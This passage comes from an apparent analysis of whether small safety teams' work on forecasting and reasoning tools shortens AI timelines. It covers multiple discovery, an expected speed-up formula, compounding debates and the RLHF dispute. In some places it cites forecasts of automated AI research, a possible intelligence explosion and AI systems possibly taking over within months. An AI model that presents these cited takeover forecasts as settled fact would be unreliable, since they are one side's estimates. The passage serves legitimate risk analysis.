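| Short-range forecasting | Strong in finance, moderate elsewhere | Best systems are roughly level with top humans; general models are about six months behind specialists | Well |
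| Long-range and causal forecasting | Moderate for selling forecasts, weak for testing them | Products exist, with little evidence of accuracy | Partly |
| Reasoning without checkable answers | Strong for useful advice, weaker for proving that it is true | Improving with general models; hard to train or measure | Partly |
| Provenance tracking | Moderate for citations, weak for records that outsiders can audit | Common in a basic form | Well for citations, poorly for open records |
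| Public deliberation | Weak | Some research by frontier developers | Well for the language skills, poorly for finished tools |

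## Independent discovery as evidence that techniques would arrive anyway

Frontier developers will very likely get better reasoning, search and short-range forecasting whether or not small teams help them. Premise 2 adds that they will get these capabilities soon after a small team would have. Nobody can rerun history without one project to test this, so the closest substitute is evidence on multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same thing. If multiple discovery is common, removing one team would usually delay a result only until the next team finished.

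### The classic lists

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, as Darwin and Wallace independently worked out evolution by natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found 1,434 after a decade of searching.

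Merton proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, repeats one of his examples. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. This is better evidence for the reply than two papers publishing the same discovery at about the same time, because the later scientists did not know of Cavendish's discoveries.

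Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. A discovery might be close to certain if fifty groups are looking for it but unlikely if only two are. He warned that if funders supported only one or a few groups, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable" within a given period.

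Chance alone could also produce a long list of multiples. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own publications, Simonton reports that a simple chance model, the Poisson distribution, predicted almost all the variation in how many people shared each discovery on the older lists. If, for illustration, each possible discovery had one successful discoverer on average, the model would predict that 37% are never made, 37% are made by one person, and 26% are made by two or more. About two in five of the discoveries made would be multiples, even though more than a third of all possible discoveries would never happen. Simonton concluded that many potential discoveries are in fact never made, so the course of science is far from fixed.

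### Measured rates

A list of 1,434 multiple discoveries can't show whether such discoveries are common or rare, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to count both.

| Evidence | How duplicates show up | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project | About 2.5% of projects |
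| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Teams deposit protein structures in a shared database before publishing | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the same new technical word in the same year | 5.6% of words |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office rules on rival claims to one invention | 0.02% of applications |

The survey figure is double the 1.2% because the average respondent was presumably about halfway through a project. The protein data are the most convincing, since almost every team in the field deposits its results, even when another team finishes first. Clancy thinks the figure for evolutionary medicine is too high, because one author may have used the same new word in two papers. Clancy's overall estimate for scientific papers is 2–3%.

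The review also gives a figure of 8% for inventions that someone reinvents over a later decade, but this figure is much weaker. The patent office later used about 14% of a large sample of US patents as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants could have narrowed their claims and tried again. In a separate sample, 56% of applications received such a rejection at some point and 32% never became patents. The 8% figure relies on the unrealistic assumption that all of those failures were due to a lack of novelty. In that case, 57% of the rejected applications never became patents (32 divided by 56), and 57% of 14% is 8%.

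Clancy calls this an upper bound and hesitates to put much weight on it. The estimate may include people who copied an invention and tried to patent it. It also leaves out people who found the earlier patent and gave up, so the true rate of reinvention could even be higher.

### From a rate to a lag

These rates describe people who make the same discovery at about the same time, whereas premise 2 is about how long the world would wait if one of them had never started. Clancy roughly converts one to the other by supposing a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes a given idea. The chance that nobody publishes it for twenty years is then 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the 2–3% instead applies to a two-year project, that chance rises to 74–82%.

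Under the same assumption, if the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2.5% each year, it takes about 27 years for the odds to be even that someone has. If the chance is 10%, it takes between six and seven years. For the odds to be even after only 60 days, the yearly chance would have to be about 98.5%. A team that claims a typical lag of two months is therefore claiming that its technique is far more likely to be published by someone else within a year than the idea in an average scientific paper.

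That claim may well be true, because researchers crowd around problems that look important. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy suggests that the chance of someone finding an important idea in a given year might be 10%, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody finds it in twenty years. The 10% is only illustrative, and even at that rate the idea would probably take years to arrive.

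Other researchers are least likely to independently discover ideas that turn out to be important but don't look important beforehand. Few people search for them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else tries. For example, an odd way of getting a model to examine its own assumptions may not look valuable at first, even if it later proves useful for general reasoning, whereas a better way to train models on resolved forecasting questions looks valuable before anyone starts work on it.

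### Evidence from breakthroughs

Two studies from 2025 look directly at important papers. Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it cites. The index is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), where *i* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *j* is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *k* is the number that cite only its references. It approaches 1 when later researchers cite the paper but not its references.

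Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2. They counted two papers as versions of the same breakthrough if both had the same most-cited reference, assuming that both had replaced the same earlier work. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples. A few groups of matching papers were much larger than a Poisson model would predict, which makes sense if some problems attract far more people than others.

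However, two papers can replace the same earlier work without being independent. The study's examples include the double helix, which it credits to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data before they finished their model.

The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a paper's score can collapse when one discoverer cites another. In 1964 Peter Higgs cited a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had independently proposed the same explanation of why particles have mass. Without that citation, Higgs's paper would rank in the top 1.3% for disruption instead of the bottom 0.1%.

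Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on the network of citations between physics papers, placing papers close together if later researchers use them in similar ways. They found 18,417 closest pairs from the same year, then checked by hand the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 acknowledged an independent discovery by someone else, and 30 reported a finding that the same authors had also published in another paper. Because the method had already picked out papers that looked like duplicates, 34 in 80 is not an estimate of how often important findings in general are discovered independently.

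Neither study estimates what share of breakthroughs someone else would have made anyway. They also provide little evidence about how much later those breakthroughs would have come, especially since Kim and colleagues considered only pairs from the same year.

### Hidden duplicates and missing years

Measured rates of independent discovery are probably too low. Merton noted that scientists keep their early work secret for fear that someone else will make the discovery first. A researcher who learns that another team has just published may drop the project and leave no record of it. In the 1966 survey, 63% of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once.

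Publication also hides long lags. If a second team would have needed three more years, its members will read the first team's paper and never make the discovery themselves. A historian then sees only one discovery, even though another team would have made it later. The recorded pairs are mostly near ties, so they are not good evidence that lags are usually short.

We can observe a long lag between independent discoveries when later researchers don't know about the first one. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) gives examples of both short and long lags. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used to add up powers of whole numbers, appeared in Japan in 1712 and in Switzerland in 1713. Johannes Kepler classified certain ways of tiling a flat surface in 1619, and three other people rediscovered the classification between 1887 and 1907.

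Wars have sometimes separated whole research communities. After the First World War broke out, scientists on the two sides largely stopped citing each other. According to research that Clancy reviews, the subjects of their papers also drifted apart, which would be surprising if both sides were bound to make the same discoveries in the same order. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with, although Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind. AI researchers today share far more than those communities did, so one group should usually match another's discoveries sooner.

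### Dated cases in machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually post papers online as soon as they finish them, which makes it possible to date some cases quite precisely.

| Technique | First appearance | Later appearance | Gap | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | December 2013 | January 2014 | 27 days | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | July 2020, among players of a game | January 2022, in a Google paper | About 18 months | Probably |
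| o1-style reasoning | September 2024, from OpenAI | January 2025, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | 130 days | No, OpenAI had given a hint |

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data such as images into short descriptions and to generate new data from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted the method on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra independently developed essentially the same method and posted it on 16 January 2014. If Kingma and Welling had never worked on the idea, the field would have had it about a month later. The argument that capabilities are coming anyway depends on cases like this one, although this case is well known partly because the two papers appeared so close together.

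Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the summer of 2020, the text adventure game AI Dungeon gave players access to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. Within weeks, players on the forum 4chan found that the model did better at arithmetic if they had a character explain the working step by step. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described a similar trick in a February 2021 paper. In November 2021, a team that included Google researchers reported training models to write their working on a "scratchpad". Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named chain-of-thought prompting and tested it systematically in January 2022, after which it spread very quickly.

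This history strongly supports the claim that such techniques would arrive eventually. Once a good enough model existed, hobbyists found the technique almost at once and professionals kept finding versions of it, so its discovery didn't depend on any single team. But the history also gives reason to doubt that useful techniques reach developers quickly. Most researchers overlooked this one for a year and a half, even though it was easy to try and people had described it in public.

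Merton noticed that a published discovery can get lost among everything else scientists publish until someone makes it again. So there is one delay before someone finds a technique and another before the people who could use it pay attention. A safety team that publishes a clear paper with good experiments could shorten the second delay, even if a stranger on a forum had the idea first.

The third case involves copying as well as discovery. When OpenAI released its preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users but disclosed that the basic method was reinforcement learning and more time to think. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, and explained how the model had been trained. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same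 day. Both companies had mainly rewarded their models for reaching correct final answers, without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders had expected.

DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked out the details separately, but both knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved. Knowing this saves rivals months of work on approaches that fail. The 130 days therefore measure how long it took to follow OpenAI, not how long it would have taken without OpenAI. But DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, so it was already moving in this direction. It might have reached the same method in a year or so without that knowledge, though nobody can know.

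A shared hint may also take years to lead to a result. Whitty describes how Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently made major advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013. Both relied on a breakthrough that other mathematicians had made in 2005.

### How many people could find a technique

The number of groups that could discover a machine learning technique depends partly on how much computing power the discovery takes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the original papers. About half used no more than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which many universities and start-ups can afford.

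The innovations that needed little compute included the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors at Google trained their models on a single machine with eight chips that were much slower than H100s. When an idea takes little compute to discover, more groups can look for it, so it is more likely that another group would have found it if the first had not. A small safety team could also be the first to find something very important.

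Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, innovations that companies kept secret, and much of the later testing of ideas on large models. For innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required was growing about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the cost of computing was falling. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Small teams would then find fewer techniques of this kind, and a frontier developer could easily test those they did find.

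Some innovations matter far more than others. One study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

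They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7, and the smaller innovations together multiplied it by 2.6. The product is roughly the 3,360-fold gain that they could account for. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

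Most of the measured progress therefore came from two innovations and the growth in computing that made them effective. This finding is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. If it is broadly right, a typical small improvement to training would hardly matter to general AI, even if nobody ever rediscovered it. That supports the reply's premise 3, that the project supplies little that developers lack, but it does not show that the lag is short.

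The lag matters much more for a rare large innovation. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published an influential rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. The rule contained a mistake that made large training runs several times less efficient than they could have been, and the companies paying for those runs had a strong incentive to find it. Even so, nobody published a correction until DeepMind's Chinchilla paper in 2022, although some developers may have noticed the problem privately.

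Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an innovation of this kind can look unimpressive in a small experiment. A team with little computing power might publish one without realising its value, which a frontier developer could then discover by trying it at scale.

### Judging the lag for a particular project

Multiple discovery is good evidence that frontier developers will eventually find most techniques that they can see would be valuable, but much weaker evidence that they will find any particular one within a few months. The gaps in the dated cases range from 27 days to about two years, and short gaps are easier to see in the record than long ones. The measured rates come mostly from human scientists in other fields. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at frontier developers, which lets those companies try many more ideas, so lags may well be shorter than they used to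 be, but there are no comparable measurements yet of how much shorter.

A team can learn more from its own situation than from these averages. It can check whether other groups are working on the same problem, whether the model or data that makes the technique possible has only just appeared, and whether a small test would show the benefit. Someone applying standard reinforcement learning to a new set of resolved forecasting questions has many competitors, including specialist start-ups and university groups, so a lag of several months is a reasonable guess. Someone with an unusual method for teaching models to weigh philosophical arguments may have almost none, so the lag could plausibly be several years.

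## Calculating how much a small contribution shortens timelines

To work out how many days of preparation its project would take from the world, a team needs to know the lag and also estimate how much the project improves AI, and whether the improvement is a single step forward or a lasting change of pace. From these it can calculate the speed-up, the number of days by which the project brings forward a given level of general AI capability. The most important level is the one at which AI becomes extremely dangerous, referred to below as the threshold.

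### Level effects and rate effects

A level effect is a one-off step forward in capability, measured in days of ordinary progress. Suppose a team publishes a training technique that makes models as good as they would otherwise have been ten days later. The size of the step, *S*, is ten days. If another group would have found the technique 90 days later, and the threshold is two years away, models are slightly better for 90 days and then no better than they would have been anyway. They reach the threshold on the same date, so the speed-up is zero. If nobody else would have found the technique before the threshold, models stay ten days ahead until they reach it, and the speed-up is ten days.

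A rate effect is a change in the pace of later progress. Suppose the technique also helps AI researchers with their own work, so that the field moves 0.5% faster (*g*) until the other group catches up 90 days later (*L*). The field gains *g* × *L*, or 0.45 days. The pace then returns to what it would have been, but researchers keep the discoveries they have already made, so the threshold still comes 0.45 days sooner.

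Let *p* be the chance that nobody else finds the result before the threshold. Then:

expected speed-up = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*gL*

The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Case | *p* | *S* | *g* | *L* | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10 days | 0.5% | 90 days | 0.9 days |
| Few others are looking | 50% | 10 days | 0.5% | 90 days | 5.2 days |
| Longer lag | 5% | 10 days | 0.5% | 365 days | 2.2 days |
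| Very useful to AI researchers | 5% | 10 days | 5% | 90 days | 4.8 days |
| Hardly useful to other developers | 5% | 1 day | 0.05% | 90 days | 0.1 days |

At the starting point, more than half of the expected speed-up comes from the 5% chance that nobody else finds the technique in time. A team that considers only the case where "someone would have done this within three months" therefore leaves out most of the expected speed-up.

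The formula also leaves out the technique's rate effect in the unlikely case that nobody else finds it. The effect would then last until the threshold. With a year to go, that is another 1.8 days in this case, which adds 0.1 days to the first estimate and 0.9 days to the second.

### Estimating the step and the chance

A team that has measured how much its technique improves training efficiency can convert the gain into days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve, while the computation developers use for training grows four- to fivefold. Combined, these trends are equivalent to a roughly 13.5-fold increase in computation each year. A technique that makes training more efficient by a fraction *e* is therefore equivalent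 to 365 × ln(1 + *e*) / ln(13.5) days of progress, or ten days for a gain of 7.4%.

Together, the smaller innovations that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for multiplied training efficiency by 2.6. At the same pace, this is about 134 days of progress, which took the whole field many years of work. Ten days would be about one-thirteenth of that, a lot for one ordinary technique, although the 2.6 figure excludes reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

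Benchmark scores give another way to convert capability gains into time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the index grows by 15 points a year, so one point is about 24 days of progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so ten days of progress is less than half the difference between those two models.

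The chance *p* depends on how long others would take to find the technique and how much time they have. If someone is equally likely to find it on any given day, the chance that nobody has found it by the threshold is *e*^(−*T*/*L*), where *T* is the time left, *L* is the average wait and *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

| Average wait for another discoverer | Threshold in 9 months | Threshold in 2 years | Threshold in 5 years |
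|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5% | Under 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 1 year | 47% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 86% | 67% | 37% |

The reply therefore gets weaker as the threshold approaches. A technique that others would take a year to find is very likely coming anyway if dangerous AI is five years off, but with only nine months left, the chance is about even. This matters now because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire staff of human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. But *p* stays the same if AI-assisted research shortens lags as fast as the time left shrinks.

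### Whether small early gains grow

Some people think estimates like these are far too low because progress builds on itself. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* illustrates the worry with two exponential curves of AI capability. One gets a small boost early on, pulls further and further ahead, and reaches a line marking the first "lethal" AI much sooner. Conjecture concludes that a slight increase now can make catastrophe come significantly sooner.

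Rohin Shah answered that if capability *C* grows exponentially, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, compounding doesn't change how much a contribution shortens timelines, so a builder only has to estimate how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same step.

Without the project, capability at time *t* is *C*₀e^(*kt*). If the project raises capability by a fraction *m* today, it becomes *C*₀(1 + *m*)e^(*kt*), which equals *C*₀e^(*k*(*t* + *s*)) with *s* = ln(1 + *m*)/*k*. The project therefore moves the whole curve earlier by *s*, however far away the threshold is. If capability doubles every year, a 2% improvement moves the curve by about ten days. After five doublings, the gap in capability between the two curves is 32 times as large, but capability is also growing 32 times as fast, so the curve without the project is still about ten days behind.

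Shah also pointed out that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph equalled between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe, which is why the boosted curve arrives much earlier.

One of the post's authors replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now. At 20% annual growth, that becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, then at both points the extra money is 2% of the total and puts investment 40 days ahead of where it would have been.

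Shah's result holds whenever the pace of progress depends only on the present level of capability. This includes hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, though another commenter thought compounding might then bring the date forward by more. If capability *C* grows at a rate d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*), the time the field takes to get from one level to another is the integral of 1/*f*(*C*) between them, whatever the start date. A project that lifts capability from *C*₁ to *C*₂ therefore saves the time that stretch would have taken and leaves the time for every later stretch unchanged.

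Compounding matters to a rate effect. If better models speed up research, a technique can leave the field slightly ahead even after someone else finds it, because researchers were using those models in the meantime. This gain belongs in *g*, and a team that includes it there shouldn't add more for compounding.

### Inputs that follow the calendar

The pace of AI progress depends on chip factories and trained people as well as on how good AI already is. Factories take years to build and people take years to train, and a new technique does little to speed up either. Dependence on these inputs mostly makes a level effect shrink.

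Suppose a project does work that would have taken the whole field ten days. By the time of the threshold, the field has twice as many researchers and chips, for reasons unrelated to the project. The larger field could have done the same work in five days, so the project brings the threshold forward by only five days. More generally, let *X* be the part of the field's effort that grows over time regardless of capability. If the field's pace is *X* multiplied by a factor that depends on capability, the final gain is *S* multiplied by today's *X* and divided by *X* at the threshold. If *X* is constant, the gain stays at *S*, as Shah said.

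Paul Christiano roughly guessed the size of this effect in a comment on Conjecture's post. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Investment, computing power, researcher training and product development would all advance in response, but by less than a year, because they take time. He was judging the situation in 2023 and gave no calculation.

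A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, replied to him with some preliminary evidence against his view, drawn from past advances in AI and other technologies. If a sudden leap only brought later progress forward, slower progress should have followed it. The researcher's team found that large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. The team had a small dataset and did no rigorous statistics, so this is only a weak reason to expect gains to last.

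A technical advance may save no time if it can't be used until more chips are available. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. A technique that is ahead of the hardware then saves no time at first, and another group may find it before the hardware arrives.

The same reasoning shows how a small gain could grow. If governments cut the computing power available for AI research to a fifth of its current level before the threshold, and progress slowed in proportion, work that takes ten days now would take 50 days then. A project that had already done that work would bring the threshold forward by 50 days.

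### When AI does the research

As AI systems take over research, less of the effort behind progress depends on the date and more depends on how good the systems are. Level effects should therefore shrink less than Christiano guessed in 2023, but even runaway growth wouldn't make them larger than *S*.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems do all the research on AI software, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of the software's power takes a month. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, where *r* is the number of times the software's power doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles.

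| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

In the explosive case, where *r* = 3, a project that does half the work of the first doubling brings every later milestone forward by 15 days, while one that does half the work of the fifth brings later milestones forward by only 2.4 days. If *r* is 0.7, doing half the work of the fifth doubling saves 50 days, because that doubling is harder and would have taken the field much longer. Forethought quotes an estimate of *r* = 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, so it isn't certain whether later contributions would save more time than early ones.

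Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress had entered a self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026, meaning that it would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff. By their rough calculation, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models improved by 16 points. That is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) is about 1.09), which is too low, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain. But Cunningham and colleagues add that the per-point figure has been rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration may not be far off.

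Newer evidence suggests it may be close. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic and published its findings in November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's internal capability score grew by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR's best estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

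According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubling of pace doesn't by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since Anthropic's other inputs were growing too. METR thought that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain it, but the public version of its report leaves out its evidence.

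For a small project, the most important change is in *g*. When people did all the research, a better model did little to speed up work on the next one. Now it can help with that work directly. These figures allow two rough checks on the illustrative 0.5%.

The first case is a tool that helps AI companies with their research but doesn't improve their models, such as a program that predicts which experiments will work. If METR is right, AI as a whole makes Anthropic's progress about 72% faster (80% of the extra 0.9). To have a *g* of 0.5%, a tool would have to contribute about 1/144 of that speedup. This is possible for a very good research tool that the leading companies all adopt, but very unlikely for one that helps voters compare party manifestos.

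For a technique that improves the models themselves, 0.5% could be too low. A ten-day step is about 0.4 points on the Epoch index. If each point makes research 9% more productive, that step would make it nearly 4% more productive. On the figures above, software accounts for roughly two-fifths of progress, so overall progress would be about 1.5% faster. Putting this into the formula doubles the speed-up at the starting point from 0.9 to 1.8 days. The true speed-up is probably smaller, because the 9% is generous and the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Developers also can't use a training technique until they train a new model with it, and that wait could take up much of a 90-day lag. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts.

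### What a lost day is worth

Two projects that shorten timelines equally can do different amounts of harm, because some days of preparation are worth more than others. Christiano expects days close to the threshold to be the most valuable, because safety researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and more people take the risk seriously. He thought most safety work done in 2023 was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe.

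This matters if a gain shrinks over time. Suppose a project moves AI forward by ten days now but brings the threshold forward by only five. People lose ten days of preparing with today's models and get five days back later, when progress is slower than it would have been and they have more advanced models to study. If those later days are worth twice as much, the loss and gain cancel out. If they are worth ten times as much, speeding AI up has done good overall. But Christiano thought in 2023 that faster AI progress in general was probably harmful on balance, though less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the time they would get back.

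That defence mostly no longer applies if the threshold is near. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. On that view, the valuable days are already here, and little time is left to regain any that are lost. A rate effect now shortens the period that Christiano most wanted to lengthen.

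When progress is faster, the same technique also shortens timelines by fewer days. An improvement of one point took about 24 days at 15 points a year, but takes about 13 days at 29. If AI speeds up safety research and government planning as much as it speeds up capabilities, people can do nearly twice as much in each day, so the total loss is about the same. If preparation depends on slow human institutions, people lose fewer days and can't do more in each, so the total loss is smaller. The loss would be larger if preparation sped up even more than capabilities, or if a few days near the end decided whether a safeguard was ready.

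### How much of this is guesswork

All four numbers in the formula are uncertain. *S* is the easiest to estimate because a team can test its technique, although results from a small test may not hold in a large model. The history of independent discovery gives only a broad range for *L*. *p* also depends on when the threshold will be reached, and forecasters revised their estimates of that date by more than a year in a single autumn.

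*g* is the least certain term. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how much research effort increases when models improve. AI companies don't publish what they spend on running AI systems for research, and attempts to measure how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips have been inconclusive. Even how much AI speeds up programmers now is disputed. In its August update, the AI Futures Project considered evidence ranging from 1.04 to 4 times normal speed, and one of its forecasters settled on 2 by judgement.

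These uncertainties multiply. With *p* at 1%, *S* at 2 days, *g* at 0.05% and *L* at 60 days, the expected speed-up is about an hour. With *p* at 60%, *S* at 20 days, *g* at 2% and *L* at a year, it is 15 days, or 300 times as long. Both sets of numbers could describe a real project that trains better forecasters. A team should therefore calculate a range, and find out which guess affects it most, before calling the speed-up negligible.

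A comment on Conjecture's post suggests a way to check such estimates from the top down, using three numbers for safety research as a whole:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1% to 10%.
- *B* is how much those researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
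- *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good of speeding up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10.

Multiplying these numbers gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. The commenter then lowered this to about 1%, partly because AI progress depends on chips and experience with products as well as research.

Most of the disagreement is about *B*. The commenter believed that many people in AI safety would put it at 100%, or at 1,000% for the most useful work, and agreed that at 1,000% it would be a major consideration in choosing projects. For epistemic tools, *B* varies widely between projects. It would be close to zero for the argument-mapping tool described earlier, but could be 100% or more for the published training method.

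## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback and over publishing safety research

Safety researchers have argued for years about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they developed and which was used in ChatGPT. Much of the argument is about how soon companies would have had it without them.

RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request and choose the best. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a first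 step towards more ambitious safety methods, such as having two models argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges.

### Christiano's defence

Critics said that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied in part that safety researchers are a small share of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the last. Their accidental contribution should therefore be a small part of total progress, although he accepted that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion. In another discussion, he gave a rough estimate that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored spillovers into capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He estimated that even an extra 10% working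 directly on capabilities would add only about 3%.

He thought RLHF had made little difference to revenue so far, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. It would matter more as models improved, but by then more people would have a reason to develop it. If that is right, the lag before others develop RLHF shrinks as it becomes more valuable, and the harm is limited to any period when it was already valuable and nobody else had it.

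One commenter objected that if RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work on it had achieved nothing. He replied that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. That is a fair answer, but it means he also has to count the resulting speed-up in AI progress as a harm. He did so in a footnote added long afterwards, where he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster in 2017–2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He put himself among the 100 people who had most sped up AI in that period, but not among the top ten.

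Christiano said it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant, but he didn't think it was a major harm, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. His reasoning holds only if the number of people preparing depends on how impressive AI looks, so that ChatGPT arriving a week early also brings the preparation forward by a week. If the number depends more on how long people take to train, the lost week comes near the end, when far more people are working to reduce the risk.

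He was less sure of the benefits. Most of the methods he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected some of them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. The best argument he had heard against the value of his work was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at small scale.

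### Habryka's objections

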